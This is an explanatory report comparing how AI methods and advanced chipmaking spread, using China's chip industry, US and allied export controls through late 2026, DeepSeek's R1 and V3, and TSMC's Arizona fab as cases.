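# Why chip manufacturing spreads more slowly than AI algorithms, and how far China has caught up

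## What it means to copy a chip or an algorithm

Modern AI depends on algorithms and advanced chips, which spread at very different speeds. An algorithm is a procedure for building or training a model, written in mathematics and code. The model runs on advanced chips, pieces of silicon that each carry billions of tiny switches called transistors. Rival laboratories often reproduce a new algorithm within months, but the ability to manufacture the most advanced chips has stayed with a handful of firms for decades. In *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, Wong and Plummer counted three companies in 2023 that could make logic chips, the kind that calculate, at the finest scales and in commercial quantities: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States.

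Algorithmic diffusion is the spread of the ability to use or reproduce an AI method beyond its inventor. Hardware diffusion is the spread of the ability to manufacture advanced chips. China is the main test of how far hardware diffusion can go, because its government has made chipmaking a national priority and invested many billions of dollars in it, while the United States and its allies have tried to slow China's progress.

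### Having chips, designing them and making them

Getting finished chips, designing them and manufacturing them are separate abilities, though arguments about China's position in AI chips often confuse them. A Chinese company that buys or smuggles Nvidia processors, or rents time on them in a data centre abroad, gains computing power to train better models but learns almost nothing about how to make the processors.

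Design is closer to software. Engineers lay out circuits with specialised programs and, as Wong and Plummer describe, build on licensed blocks of circuitry already known to work. They then send the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Chinese firms became good at design early. In *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, Grunewald and Phenicie (2023) judged Huawei's Ascend 910 (announced in 2019) and Biren's BR100 (announced in 2022) competitive in some respects with Nvidia's A100, then the leading AI chip. On one industry benchmark, a Biren server handled 14,000 language queries a second, compared with 12,000 to 19,000 for servers with A100s. (The benchmark used a small language model, so the ranking might change on a large one.) But both companies relied on foreign foundries to make these chips, and US rules have since blocked them from doing so. Chinese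 designers now depend on what domestic factories can produce, which makes manufacturing, the third ability, the most important ability to track. The term "hardware diffusion" refers only to manufacturing.

### Text, machines and people

A technology can spread through written instructions, equipment, or skilled people. Codified knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down and send, such as a paper, a patent or code. The buyer of a machine benefits from what its builder knew without having to learn it. Tacit knowledge, or know-how, is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down.

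An AI method spreads mostly as text. A paper explains the idea, code implements it, and if the inventor also releases the trained model, anyone with enough storage can download an exact copy. In an interview Schneider published as *AI Compute 101*, the historian Chris Miller said that better chips come from better machine tools and processes, and asked what better algorithms come from. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, replied that "naively you can just say, 'Talent.'" Schneider gave the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers released it openly. Outsiders began improving it, and within a few months it could run on an iPhone.

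Copying an AI method also takes machines and skill, but of a different kind from those needed to make chips. Grunewald and Phenicie cite a figure of about 25,000 AI chips for training GPT-4, and Heim calls running such large jobs a science of its own, in which a careless team could spend ten times what it needs to. But the chips that trained last year's model can train a copy of this year's, and a follower can buy or rent them. Small experiments may give results within hours, so an inexperienced team can learn fairly fast.

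A chip process requires written information, machines and skilled people, and the written information is the easiest to get. Grunewald and Phenicie list research, licensing, inspection, reverse engineering and theft as ways of obtaining it. A competitor can cut open a finished chip and photograph its layers under an electron microscope, but the photographs leave out most of how the factory made it, including the temperatures, gas mixtures, timings and order of the cleaning steps. The machines are specialised, only a few firms build them, and governments can refuse to license their export. Grunewald and Phenicie say the know-how requires large numbers of technicians and engineers with years of experience, and even TSMC found it slow to transfer when it opened a factory in Arizona.

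Governments have therefore aimed their controls mainly at goods they can stop at a port. The United States did once try to control AI in its codified form, with a January 2025 rule that placed the trained parameters of certain AI models under export control. The government announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the provision in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

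### How a factory makes a chip

Chipmaking starts with quartz. Suppliers purify and melt it, form it into cylinders of very pure silicon, and slice these into thin discs called wafers (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). The wafers go to a chip factory, or fab, where machines build up the circuits one layer at a time.

For each layer, a deposition tool first covers the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or silicon. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine uses light to print a pattern in that coating. Developing the coating washes part of it away, and an etching tool then removes the film wherever the coating is gone. Between these steps, other machines clean the wafer, polish it flat or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. Each new layer must line up with the layers beneath it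 to within a few nanometres (billionths of a metre). Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment "overlay".

An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and making it can take more than a thousand steps and about three months. This greatly limits how fast anyone can learn to make chips, because an engineer who changes a setting near the start may wait weeks to find out whether the finished transistors are any better.

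At the end of the route, the fab tests the circuits. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon for individual chips, and mounts the working ones with their electrical connections. AI chips have made this last stage harder. Nvidia's H100 package holds one large processor die and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (five in some versions). High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of memory dies stacked and placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. A country that wants to make AI chips by itself therefore has to master advanced memory and packaging as well as the processor.

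The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and gives it a label such as "7 nm" or "N3". The number once referred to a dimension on the chip but no longer does, and Grunewald and Phenicie suggest reading it as a generation label, like 4G or 5G in mobile networks. The labels also don't match across companies. For example, Wong and Plummer put Intel's 10 nm node roughly level with the 7 nm nodes of TSMC and Samsung.

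Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), gives a fairer comparison, though it varies with the type of circuit. TSMC's N3E process, the most advanced at the end of 2023, reaches an estimated 216 MTr/mm², so a die of 100 square millimetres, about the size of a fingernail, could hold about 21.6 billion transistors. Processes can also be compared by when they entered volume production. SMIC, China's leading foundry, brought a 7 nm-class process into volume production in 2023, and TSMC did so in 2018. Such dates need checking, because companies usually make small batches on a new process, which they call risk production, well before they can make chips in quantity.

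### Yield

Density says nothing about how many of the chips work. Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that do, and a simple formula relates it to the cleanliness of the process and the size of the die:

Y = exp(−D × A)

D is the defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre of wafer, and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. The formula assumes that flaws land at random and independently of one another. A die then has D × A flaws on average, and the probability that it has none is exp(−D × A). The table applies the formula to a die the size of a phone processor and to one about as large as the H100's, with defect densities chosen for illustration.

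| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |

If a leading fab has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a follower has 0.5, the follower needs about one and a half times as many wafers to make the same number of working phone chips, and almost 25 times as many for large AI chips. A fab can therefore be good enough to supply chips for a popular phone but still be very poor at making large AI chips.

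Real fabs get somewhat better yields on large dies than the formula predicts. Flaws tend to cluster, which leaves more of the wafer clean, and designers include spare circuits so that a die with a damaging flaw can still be sold as a slightly slower product. Neither factor changes the direction of the effect.

Most of the know-how in chipmaking goes into lowering D. Every step in the route adds some flaws, and engineers reduce the total by tracing them to particular machines, chemicals and settings, one after another, over years of production. Multi-patterning raises the total again because it adds steps. A fab that lacks the best lithography machines uses it to make fine lines with extra exposures, or extra rounds of deposition and etching. The economist Samirul Ariff Othman told Lee's outlet that the additional steps bring more alignment errors and defects and lower yields.

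### The firms

Nvidia, an American company, designs the H100 and its successors but owns no fab. TSMC makes the processor dies. Intel and South Korea's Samsung also run advanced fabs, and Samsung is a large memory maker. SK Hynix, another South Korean company, makes memory, including high-bandwidth memory. All four manufacturers buy lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. ASML makes deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print with light of 193 nanometres, and is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print finer patterns in fewer steps.

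In China, Huawei designs AI chips and phone processors, SMIC manufactures them, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the main maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers, which is also stacked to make HBM. CXMT may have the easier task. Wong and Plummer point out that memory makers build to common industry specifications, so a customer can swap one supplier's chips for another's. They think this partly explains why China's new memory firms had made better progress than its logic manufacturers by 2023.

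Export controls only partly explain why so few companies make the most advanced chips. The cost of keeping up is enough on its own to make some companies drop out. UMC of Taiwan and US-based GlobalFoundries, both major foundries, decided against investing in the most advanced nodes, though neither faced anything like the restrictions on SMIC.

### Export controls from 2019 to 2025

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to any company on the list. That same year the Dutch government began withholding the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China, and Chinese chipmakers still cannot buy one.

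On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its restrictions from particular companies to all of China's advanced chip industry. The new rules banned exports of AI chips above a performance threshold, limited Chinese AI chip designers' access to foreign fabs, and restricted sales of manufacturing tools, components and design software. Japan announced controls on important tools and materials in May 2023, and the Netherlands followed in June. Their cooperation mattered a great deal because Japanese and Dutch firms dominate parts of the supply chain. The United States tightened its rules in October 2023, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more types of manufacturing tool.

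Export controls on chipmaking tools and on finished chips affect hardware diffusion differently. Tool controls slow a fab's learning. A ban on foreign AI chips, however, gives Chinese manufacturers a captive market, and Grunewald and Phenicie observe that it gives Chinese firms a reason to develop their own. The controls also make it harder to say why China is behind. SMIC has lacked both EUV machines and TSMC's long experience over the same years, so its record alone cannot show which has held it back more.

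American policy on finished chips has also changed several times. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes what happened to the H20, a processor that Nvidia deliberately weakened to stay within US limits. The Trump administration halted its sale to China in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and then announced that the government would take 15 percent of the proceeds.

### The rules in December 2026

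By 2026 the United States was licensing exports to China of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, case by case. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was also restricting imports. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences. James also reports that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

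A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers chips outside mainland China. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which is small for a modern AI data centre.

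The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials suspected that buyers there were passing chips on to China. American-owned users are exempt. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip, and the rule also gives it fewer ways to prove otherwise. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to order chips abroad through intermediaries.

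In September 2025 BIS extended its controls on listed companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Two months later it suspended the change for a year while the US and China negotiated. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

Congress may soon tighten export controls further on both chips and chipmaking tools. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican published the text of the annual defence bill, which the House could vote on that week. According to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill would ban exports to China of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for 18 months. The bill also includes the MATCH Act, which matters more for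 the spread of hardware and would press American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. McGuire said the text was softer than the original but would still cut off several critical advanced tools that suppliers are currently allowed to sell to China.

EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that in late November the proposal covered immersion DUV machines, the most capable type after EUV, and support for equipment already in Chinese fabs. It gave allies 150 days to align their own rules. The clause on support could matter as much as the one on machines, because lithography tools need regular attention from experts, and the maker's service engineers may have know-how that the customer's staff lack.

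The Netherlands opposes the act, arguing that it must decide its own export controls, and Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The Dutch have a lot of money at stake, because Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the act.

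## How AI methods spread: reasoning models and DeepSeek

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Such "reasoning models" did far better than earlier models at competition mathematics and programming. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, which roughly equalled the full version of o1 on those tasks. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and explained how it had made the model. By comparison, a chip factory takes three months to process a single batch of wafers.

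### From o1 to R1

OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favor those that earn a reward. It also showed that the model scored higher with more of this training and more time to reason. But it did not publish the algorithm, the training problems, how it rewarded answers or the model's parameters, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked but had to find out how to do it themselves.

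DeepSeek had a head start, because its researchers had already invented a suitable algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for an earlier mathematics model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they used it. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program checks each final answer against the answer key or, for code, runs tests on it. The algorithm then compares each answer's reward, r, with those of the rest of the group:

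A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. Training makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to grade the reasoning itself or write examples of good reasoning.

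DeepSeek first applied this to a model with no other training in how to answer questions. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again with a few thousand cleaned-up examples and alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on about 800,000 sample answers.

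Guo and colleagues also published their failed attempts, which had taken time and which other teams could now skip. They tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether a given step was right. They tried the kind of tree search that had worked for Go, but found that text offers too many possible continuations. They also made no progress on AIME with two small models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

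The final training of R1-Zero and R1 was cheap. According to an expanded version of the paper, it took 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about eight days and then for a little over three more. The cost was about 5% of what DeepSeek had already spent on V3, the general model both were built on, and excludes trial runs on a smaller model.

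| Date | Step | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview with scores and a general description | 0 |
| November 2024 | Alibaba releases QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that scores 50% on AIME | 2 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1, which scores 79.2%; DeepSeek releases V3 | 3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, which scores 79.8%, with its parameters and a paper | 4 |
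| June 2025 | MiniMax, another Chinese company, releases its reasoning model M1 | 9 |

DeepSeek had a working reasoning model before January. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published in December, reports that V3's final training used outputs from a model in the R1 series.

Once R1 was public, copying sped up. Within days, Jiayi Pan and other researchers at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a small model for less than $30 in computing, though on a number puzzle far easier than AIME. The company Hugging Face began an open effort to rebuild the training code and data, which DeepSeek had not released. A full-sized repeat took longer and cost more. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts the cost of the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax's M1 at $530,000, for three weeks on 512 H800s, the same number of chips DeepSeek had used.

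### Papers, downloads and people

DeepSeek learned most of its methods from published papers. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced the methods behind DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3 to the publications that introduced them. He found 17 in V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five. DeepSeek's true share is probably lower, because companies tend to cite their own work. One of the borrowed methods was training a model to predict several words ahead instead of one. Researchers at Meta published it on 30 April 2024, and eight months later DeepSeek released V3, a very large model that used a version of it.

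Ideas also spread between Chinese companies. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to the US Congress that Z.ai has adopted its competitor DeepSeek's method for reducing the cost of handling long texts.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, spread faster than papers, but they reveal less about how to train a model. A company with the machines to run R1 (DeepSeek's own instructions assume 16 H800s) can use its abilities the day it downloads the model. It can also adapt the model to its own needs, as Airbnb has done with Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch, but built a set of smaller reasoning models from the downloadable parameters of Qwen and Meta's Llama.

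People who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. This kind of spread is hard to measure, and the R1 case provides only limited evidence of it. Five of the paper's nearly 200 authors had left DeepSeek by the time the expanded version appeared. One of them, Luo Fuli, went on to lead model development at the electronics company Xiaomi. Chinese companies can also hire plenty of AI researchers without recruiting from American laboratories. Chan cites a count in which Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

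### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is an ordinary technique when the other model's owner consents, and it works very well for small models. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning over more than 10,000 steps raised its AIME score to 47.0%, while simply training it on 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, raised the score to 72.6%.

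The dispute is about distillation without consent. Anthropic said in a 2026 report that several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, had run large-scale campaigns to collect outputs from its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns, run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. The three companies now share information to stop them. On 16 April 2026 the House committee on competition with China held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

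Chan said at that hearing that the campaigns were serious and companies should prevent them, but that they "do not fully explain" China's progress. He thinks distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise as real.

In DeepSeek's own account, Guo and colleagues write that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They say only that they did not deliberately include such text in the last phase of that training. Their account covers the base model's data and does not address Anthropic's later allegation.

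The experiments in the paper suggest that R1's central advance did not depend on copied reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so there was little of it to copy, and R1-Zero learned only from checks on its final answers. Its base model, V3, might still have picked up reasoning habits from the web, so DeepSeek ran the same training on a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. That model reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. The gain shows that reasoning did not have to come from o1, but it was small next to R1's, so the test does not show how much web text helped V3. Some of DeepSeek's work, such as keeping 2,048 chips busy, could not have been learned from another model's answers.

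### What better methods saved in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, training on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and the final training in how to respond took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares V3's GPU-hours with those for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million, about 11 times as many, on H100s, a better chip.

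Most of that ratio comes from V3's design as a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts of which only a few work on any given token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion for every token. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so Llama needed about 10.9 times as much calculation (405 divided by 37), almost exactly the ratio in GPU-hours. DeepSeek's other measures included doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and scheduling the work so that chips could calculate while data moved between them. Without these measures, the extra data traffic among experts would probably have reduced the saving.

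The same arithmetic also provides a check on DeepSeek's figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's published dimensions and estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported number.

However, the comparison leaves out much of what is needed to catch up. DeepSeek states in its report that its total excludes all earlier research and test runs. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. By that estimate, V3 would have needed about 14 million GPU-hours in all, though Meta's figure also counts only training. The 5,000 hours of final training look small partly because an R1-series model had already produced some of the material, and the computing for that is counted elsewhere. The $2 price is a rental rate,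 and a company must first have access to 2,048 such chips for two months.

Comparing V3 with Llama also exaggerates DeepSeek's lead, because Meta released Llama five months earlier and chose a conservative design. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from hundreds of published models that better methods made training about 2.8 times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) added up the gains from individual methods over the same years and got about 2.1 times a year. At those rates, five months of progress would make training 1.4 or 1.5 times as efficient. DeepSeek moving ahead of the field in that time can therefore explain very little of the elevenfold gap, and most of it must come from Meta not using methods that were already available.

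That happens more often than one would expect if methods spread freely. The table of training costs in *Buy versus Build an LLM* includes gpt-oss, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that OpenAI trained with 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, and Apertus, a Swiss public model that came out nine months after V3. Apertus's developers kept the older design, with all 70 billion parameters active, and used about 6 million GPU-hours on H200s, a stronger chip.

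### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure a lag in months is to take a follower's score on some test and look up when a leading model first reached it. The answer depends heavily on the test, as the scores that Guo and colleagues report for R1 show:

| Test | R1 (January 2025) | Earlier American model | R1's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | o1, December 2024: 79.2% | about 1 month |
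| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 50.8% | more than 3 months |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | 30.1% | GPT-4o, May 2024: 38.2% | more than 8 months |

R1 nearly matched o1 in the areas where it had been trained most, but was well behind on general knowledge, which reinforcement learning does little to improve. Its most favourable results came from user votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. A week after its release, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for style. Comparing release dates can also mislead, because a laboratory may have run a model internally for months before releasing it.

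Chan judged that by April 2026 the gap was "several months or more" across a range of industry benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, programming and long tasks carried out by AI agents. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones measures nearly the same thing, because many of the best Chinese models are open and most of the best American ones are not. Individual Chinese models vary a great deal. In August 2026 Cunningham noted that Western commentators were calling Moonshot's Kimi K3 frontier-class. LongCat 2.0, which the delivery company Meituan says it trained entirely on Chinese chips, scored about the same as Google's much lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

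A lag of months is very short by the standards of chipmaking. But to stay only a few months behind, developers have to catch up again with each new generation of models.

### Cheap to invent, expensive to use

If new methods took enormous computing power to develop, export controls on chips would slow invention in China as well as training. Barnett examined 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the total computation used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half could have been developed on eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which can be shown without a full training run, although some had to be tested on thousands of chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of methods in rival countries.

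His figures are rather favourable to that conclusion because they count only the successful experiments reported in papers. They leave out failed experiments, later work to confirm that a method holds up in large models, and everything the closed laboratories never published. Among methods that needed real computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, still only a small part of what a leading company owns.

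The benefit of using a method can depend on how much computing power is available. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. They trained both at a range of small sizes. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much calculation as the transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much.

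This is because the error that more training can remove falls roughly as a power of the computation used, C, and that power can depend on the design. If the error falls as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, the saving grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). When a and b are equal, developers save the same proportion whatever the size of the run. When b is larger, the saving grows with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues found a clear difference of this kind between LSTMs and transformers, but almost none from the improvements to transformers since 2017. Those improvements help large and small developers about equally, but not very much.

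At the scale of notable 2023 models, the move from LSTMs to early transformers is projected to have cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88% of the progress the team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Total progress since 2012 was a factor of about 3,400 for a developer with the largest budgets, but may have been only about 20 for one working at a very small scale, which is less than chips improved in a decade.

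*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme model that makes the consequence easy to see. Its formula is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithm and T the computing power for training. Take a large laboratory with T = 100 and a small one with T = 10, both using an algorithm of quality 10. Their capabilities are 1,000 and 100. Now both copy an algorithm of quality 100. The large laboratory rises to 10,000 and the small one stays at 100. It has the better method, free of charge, and gets nothing from it.

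The actual effect is milder than that, and the evidence for it has weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a very long extrapolation and is sensitive to small errors in the exponents. Ho and colleagues had found little sign in the historical record that the exponents changed over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that the pattern may have arisen because researchers had ever more chips to work with, and so found methods that favour large scale. If so, laboratories that are short of chips might find methods that suit them better. Chan describes Chinese companies doing something like this by emphasising sparse designs and low-precision arithmetic.

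The Chicago group that compared V3 with Llama also ran a smaller test, which Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Three methods that help at any scale together made a small model about 3.5 times as efficient to train. The largest gains on record, of 10 to 50 times, came from methods that need scale. Josephson adds that scale also helps researchers find such methods, because they can look useless in a small trial. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson answers that "small" at a leading laboratory now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, which few outsiders have.

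Barnett's and Gundlach's findings conflict less than they seem to. The transformer's inventors needed only one machine with eight chips, and they published everything in 2017. Yet the transformer is the method whose value has grown most with scale. Chinese laboratories have far less computing power than their American competitors. So their shortage of chips does little to stop them from learning or inventing methods, but it reduces how much they gain from those methods.

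### Secrecy and the craft of large training runs

Leading AI developers are disclosing less about their methods in papers. Google described the transformer in 2017 in enough detail for anyone to build one, while OpenAI mostly reported scores for o1 in 2024. Most of the best American models are now available only as paid services. Chinese laboratories publish more, but Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used for Kimi K3. So far, secrecy has delayed followers by months. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, but that gap probably understates the delay because DeepSeek already had the algorithm and a strong base model.

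Training also involves know-how that seldom gets into papers. Guo and colleagues found that PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did much worse than GRPO when one setting was left at its usual default of 0.95, but nearly as well when that setting was raised to 1.0. A team that didn't know this could easily have concluded that PPO doesn't work for reasoning and dropped it. But one sentence was enough to pass the lesson on, and a new team can confirm it with a short run.

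The skill of managing very large training runs is harder to learn from papers. Cunningham explains that when tens of thousands of chips work on one model, a single slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others, rounding errors can spoil the calculation, and the whole cluster may have to return to its last saved state after a failure. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 without having to roll back. Meituan says it did the same with LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, though it has not disclosed how long the run took or how often machines failed. At least two Chinese companies therefore seem to have acquired this skill within a few years. However, DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

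## TSMC's fab in Arizona: manufacturing know-how moved with the owner's help

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, shows how fast advanced chipmaking can move to a new country when its owner wants it to. TSMC had the money, could buy every machine it needed, and had every reason to teach its new staff. Even so, it took four and a half years to get from the announcement to volume production, and most of that time was spent building and equipping the fab. The fab reached volume production less than a year after its first trial wafers, with yields about as good as those in Taiwan.

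### From announcement to volume production

TSMC announced the project in May 2020 as a $12 billion fab that would start making 5 nm-class chips in 2024. Construction began in April 2021. In December 2022 TSMC (2022) said the fab would make chips on N4, an improved version of its 5 nm process. The company had also started building a second fab, due to make 3 nm chips from 2026, and put the cost of the two at about $40 billion.

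In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at the first fab to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of workers who knew how to install equipment in a chip plant, and said the company was bringing in technicians from Taiwan to train local ones. Arizona's building unions objected and asked Congress to block visas for about 500 Taiwanese workers. TSMC and the unions reached an agreement that December. The fab processed its first trial wafers in April 2024 and began volume production late that year, ahead of the revised schedule and just within the original schedule.

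TSMC sent about 600 newly hired American engineers to Taiwan, many for a year or more, to work beside experienced staff in a running fab. Many documents and meetings were in Mandarin, which slowed them down. TSMC also sent engineers from Taiwan to Phoenix. In August 2024, just before volume production began, the *New York Times* reported that about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

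The fab's reported yields are good. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American business told a webinar that the share of usable chips in Phoenix was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Bloomberg. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (July 2026) describes yields as "comparable" to those in Taiwan. Both statements come from parties with an interest in the project's success, and neither gives the actual yield. But customers have behaved as if the statements were true. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that the fab now contributes to TSMC's profits.

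N4 was also fairly easy to move, because TSMC had already run it in Taiwan for about two years and fixed most of its faults. TSMC's newest process in Taiwan, 2 nm, is now two generations ahead. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports that shipments of 2 nm chips had grown enough by the third quarter of 2026 to lower TSMC's profit margin, as new processes usually do at first.

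| TSMC process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | 2022 | late 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| N3 | December 2022 | third quarter of 2027 (planned) | more than 4½ years |
| N2 | late 2025 | by the end of the decade (planned) | up to 5 years |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | no date announced | unknown |

These lags are weak evidence of how fast Arizona's engineers can learn, because TSMC chooses which process goes where. It develops each new process in Taiwan, and Taiwan's government has wanted the newest ones to stay there. The schedule for the second Arizona fab has also followed demand. In January 2024 TSMC put off 3 nm production there from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, and said its plans depended on customers and on American subsidies. Two years later it settled on the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to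 Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). By October 2026 the building was finished, workers were installing machines, and TSMC was aiming for production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Zhang's *台积电法说会* ("TSMC earnings call", 2026).

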